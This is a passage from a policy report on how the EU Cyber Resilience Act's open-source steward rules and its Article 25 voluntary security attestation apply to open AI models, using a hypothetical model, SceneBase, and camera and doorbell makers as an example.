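Early versions of the CRA had no separate category for open-source stewards. Developers feared that a vague test of "commercial activity" would give unpaid projects the same duties as companies. TechRadar's *Open source foundations unite on common standards for EU’s Cyber Resilience Act* reports that foundations helped revise the proposal and that Mike Milinkovich, the Eclipse Foundation's director, was generally pleased with the result. Legislators answered the developers' objection well, because an unpaid developer can now publish software without taking on a manufacturer's duties.

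The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, later objected that the guidance defined FOSS too narrowly, according to its *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026). The Commission responded by accepting common ways of sharing code upstream and downstream.

The coalition also wanted the Commission to confirm that organisations giving only incidental support are not stewards, but the final text does not. The words "systematically" and "sustained" already exclude most occasional help, such as a single donation of computing time. It is less clear whether a company is a steward if it has hosted a model's files for years but done nothing else, and a short example in the guidance would have helped.

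Another objection concerns communities in which many volunteers publish software independently. Nilsen raises it in *CPANSec comments to Draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act*, on behalf of a security group that serves Perl programmers. The first question in the draft's flowchart is whether an organisation is responsible for publishing the software. Nilsen proposes that an organisation answering "no" should still be able to qualify as a steward, so that a community could set up a separate support body, such as a cooperative owned by the maintainers.

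This proposal would suit open models, because the volunteers who compress them could share one body that handles vulnerability reports while still publishing their own files. The regulation seems to allow this, since Article 3(14) refers to providing support for software, not to publishing it. Neither Orrick nor the Cybersecurity Coalition reports that the Commission adopted the proposal.

The OSI welcomed the final guidance, saying it answered many of the community's "burning questions", though questions about models were apparently not prominent among them. An Eclipse Foundation working group on AI compliance met on the day the Commission published the guidance. Valiño's *Approved Minutes from the AI policy and compliance SIG meeting* records that the group found a lack of awareness of how the CRA applies to AI projects and models, and planned a possible list of questions and answers.

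### Voluntary attestation

Article 25 lets the Commission set up voluntary programmes to attest to the security of open-source software, which helps manufacturers check free components. Under recital 21, manufacturers, users and public authorities can start or pay for an attestation, as well as the developers, which helps projects with no income.

The camera maker and its doorbell-making rival could, for example, share the cost of an assessment of SceneBase. An assessor could check whether the lab signs its releases, keeps records of its training data and responds to reports of flaws. The assessor could also test the model for known kinds of attack, but could not rule out a backdoor. Both companies would still have to assess the risks in their own products, because SceneBase may be harmless in a doorbell but dangerous in a camera that opens a gate.

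If weights are data, an Article 25 programme for open-source software could cover SceneBase's loader but not its weights. The companies could still commission a private assessment of the weights, but it would have no official status under the CRA.

No attestation programme under Article 25 is known to exist as of 5 December 2026. In January, Rico (2026) invited developers and legal experts to help the Eclipse Foundation's compliance group work on attestations. In July, the Eclipse Foundation (2026) was still holding calls to explore how attestations could help manufacturers. A camera maker preparing for December 2027 should therefore plan to check free models itself.
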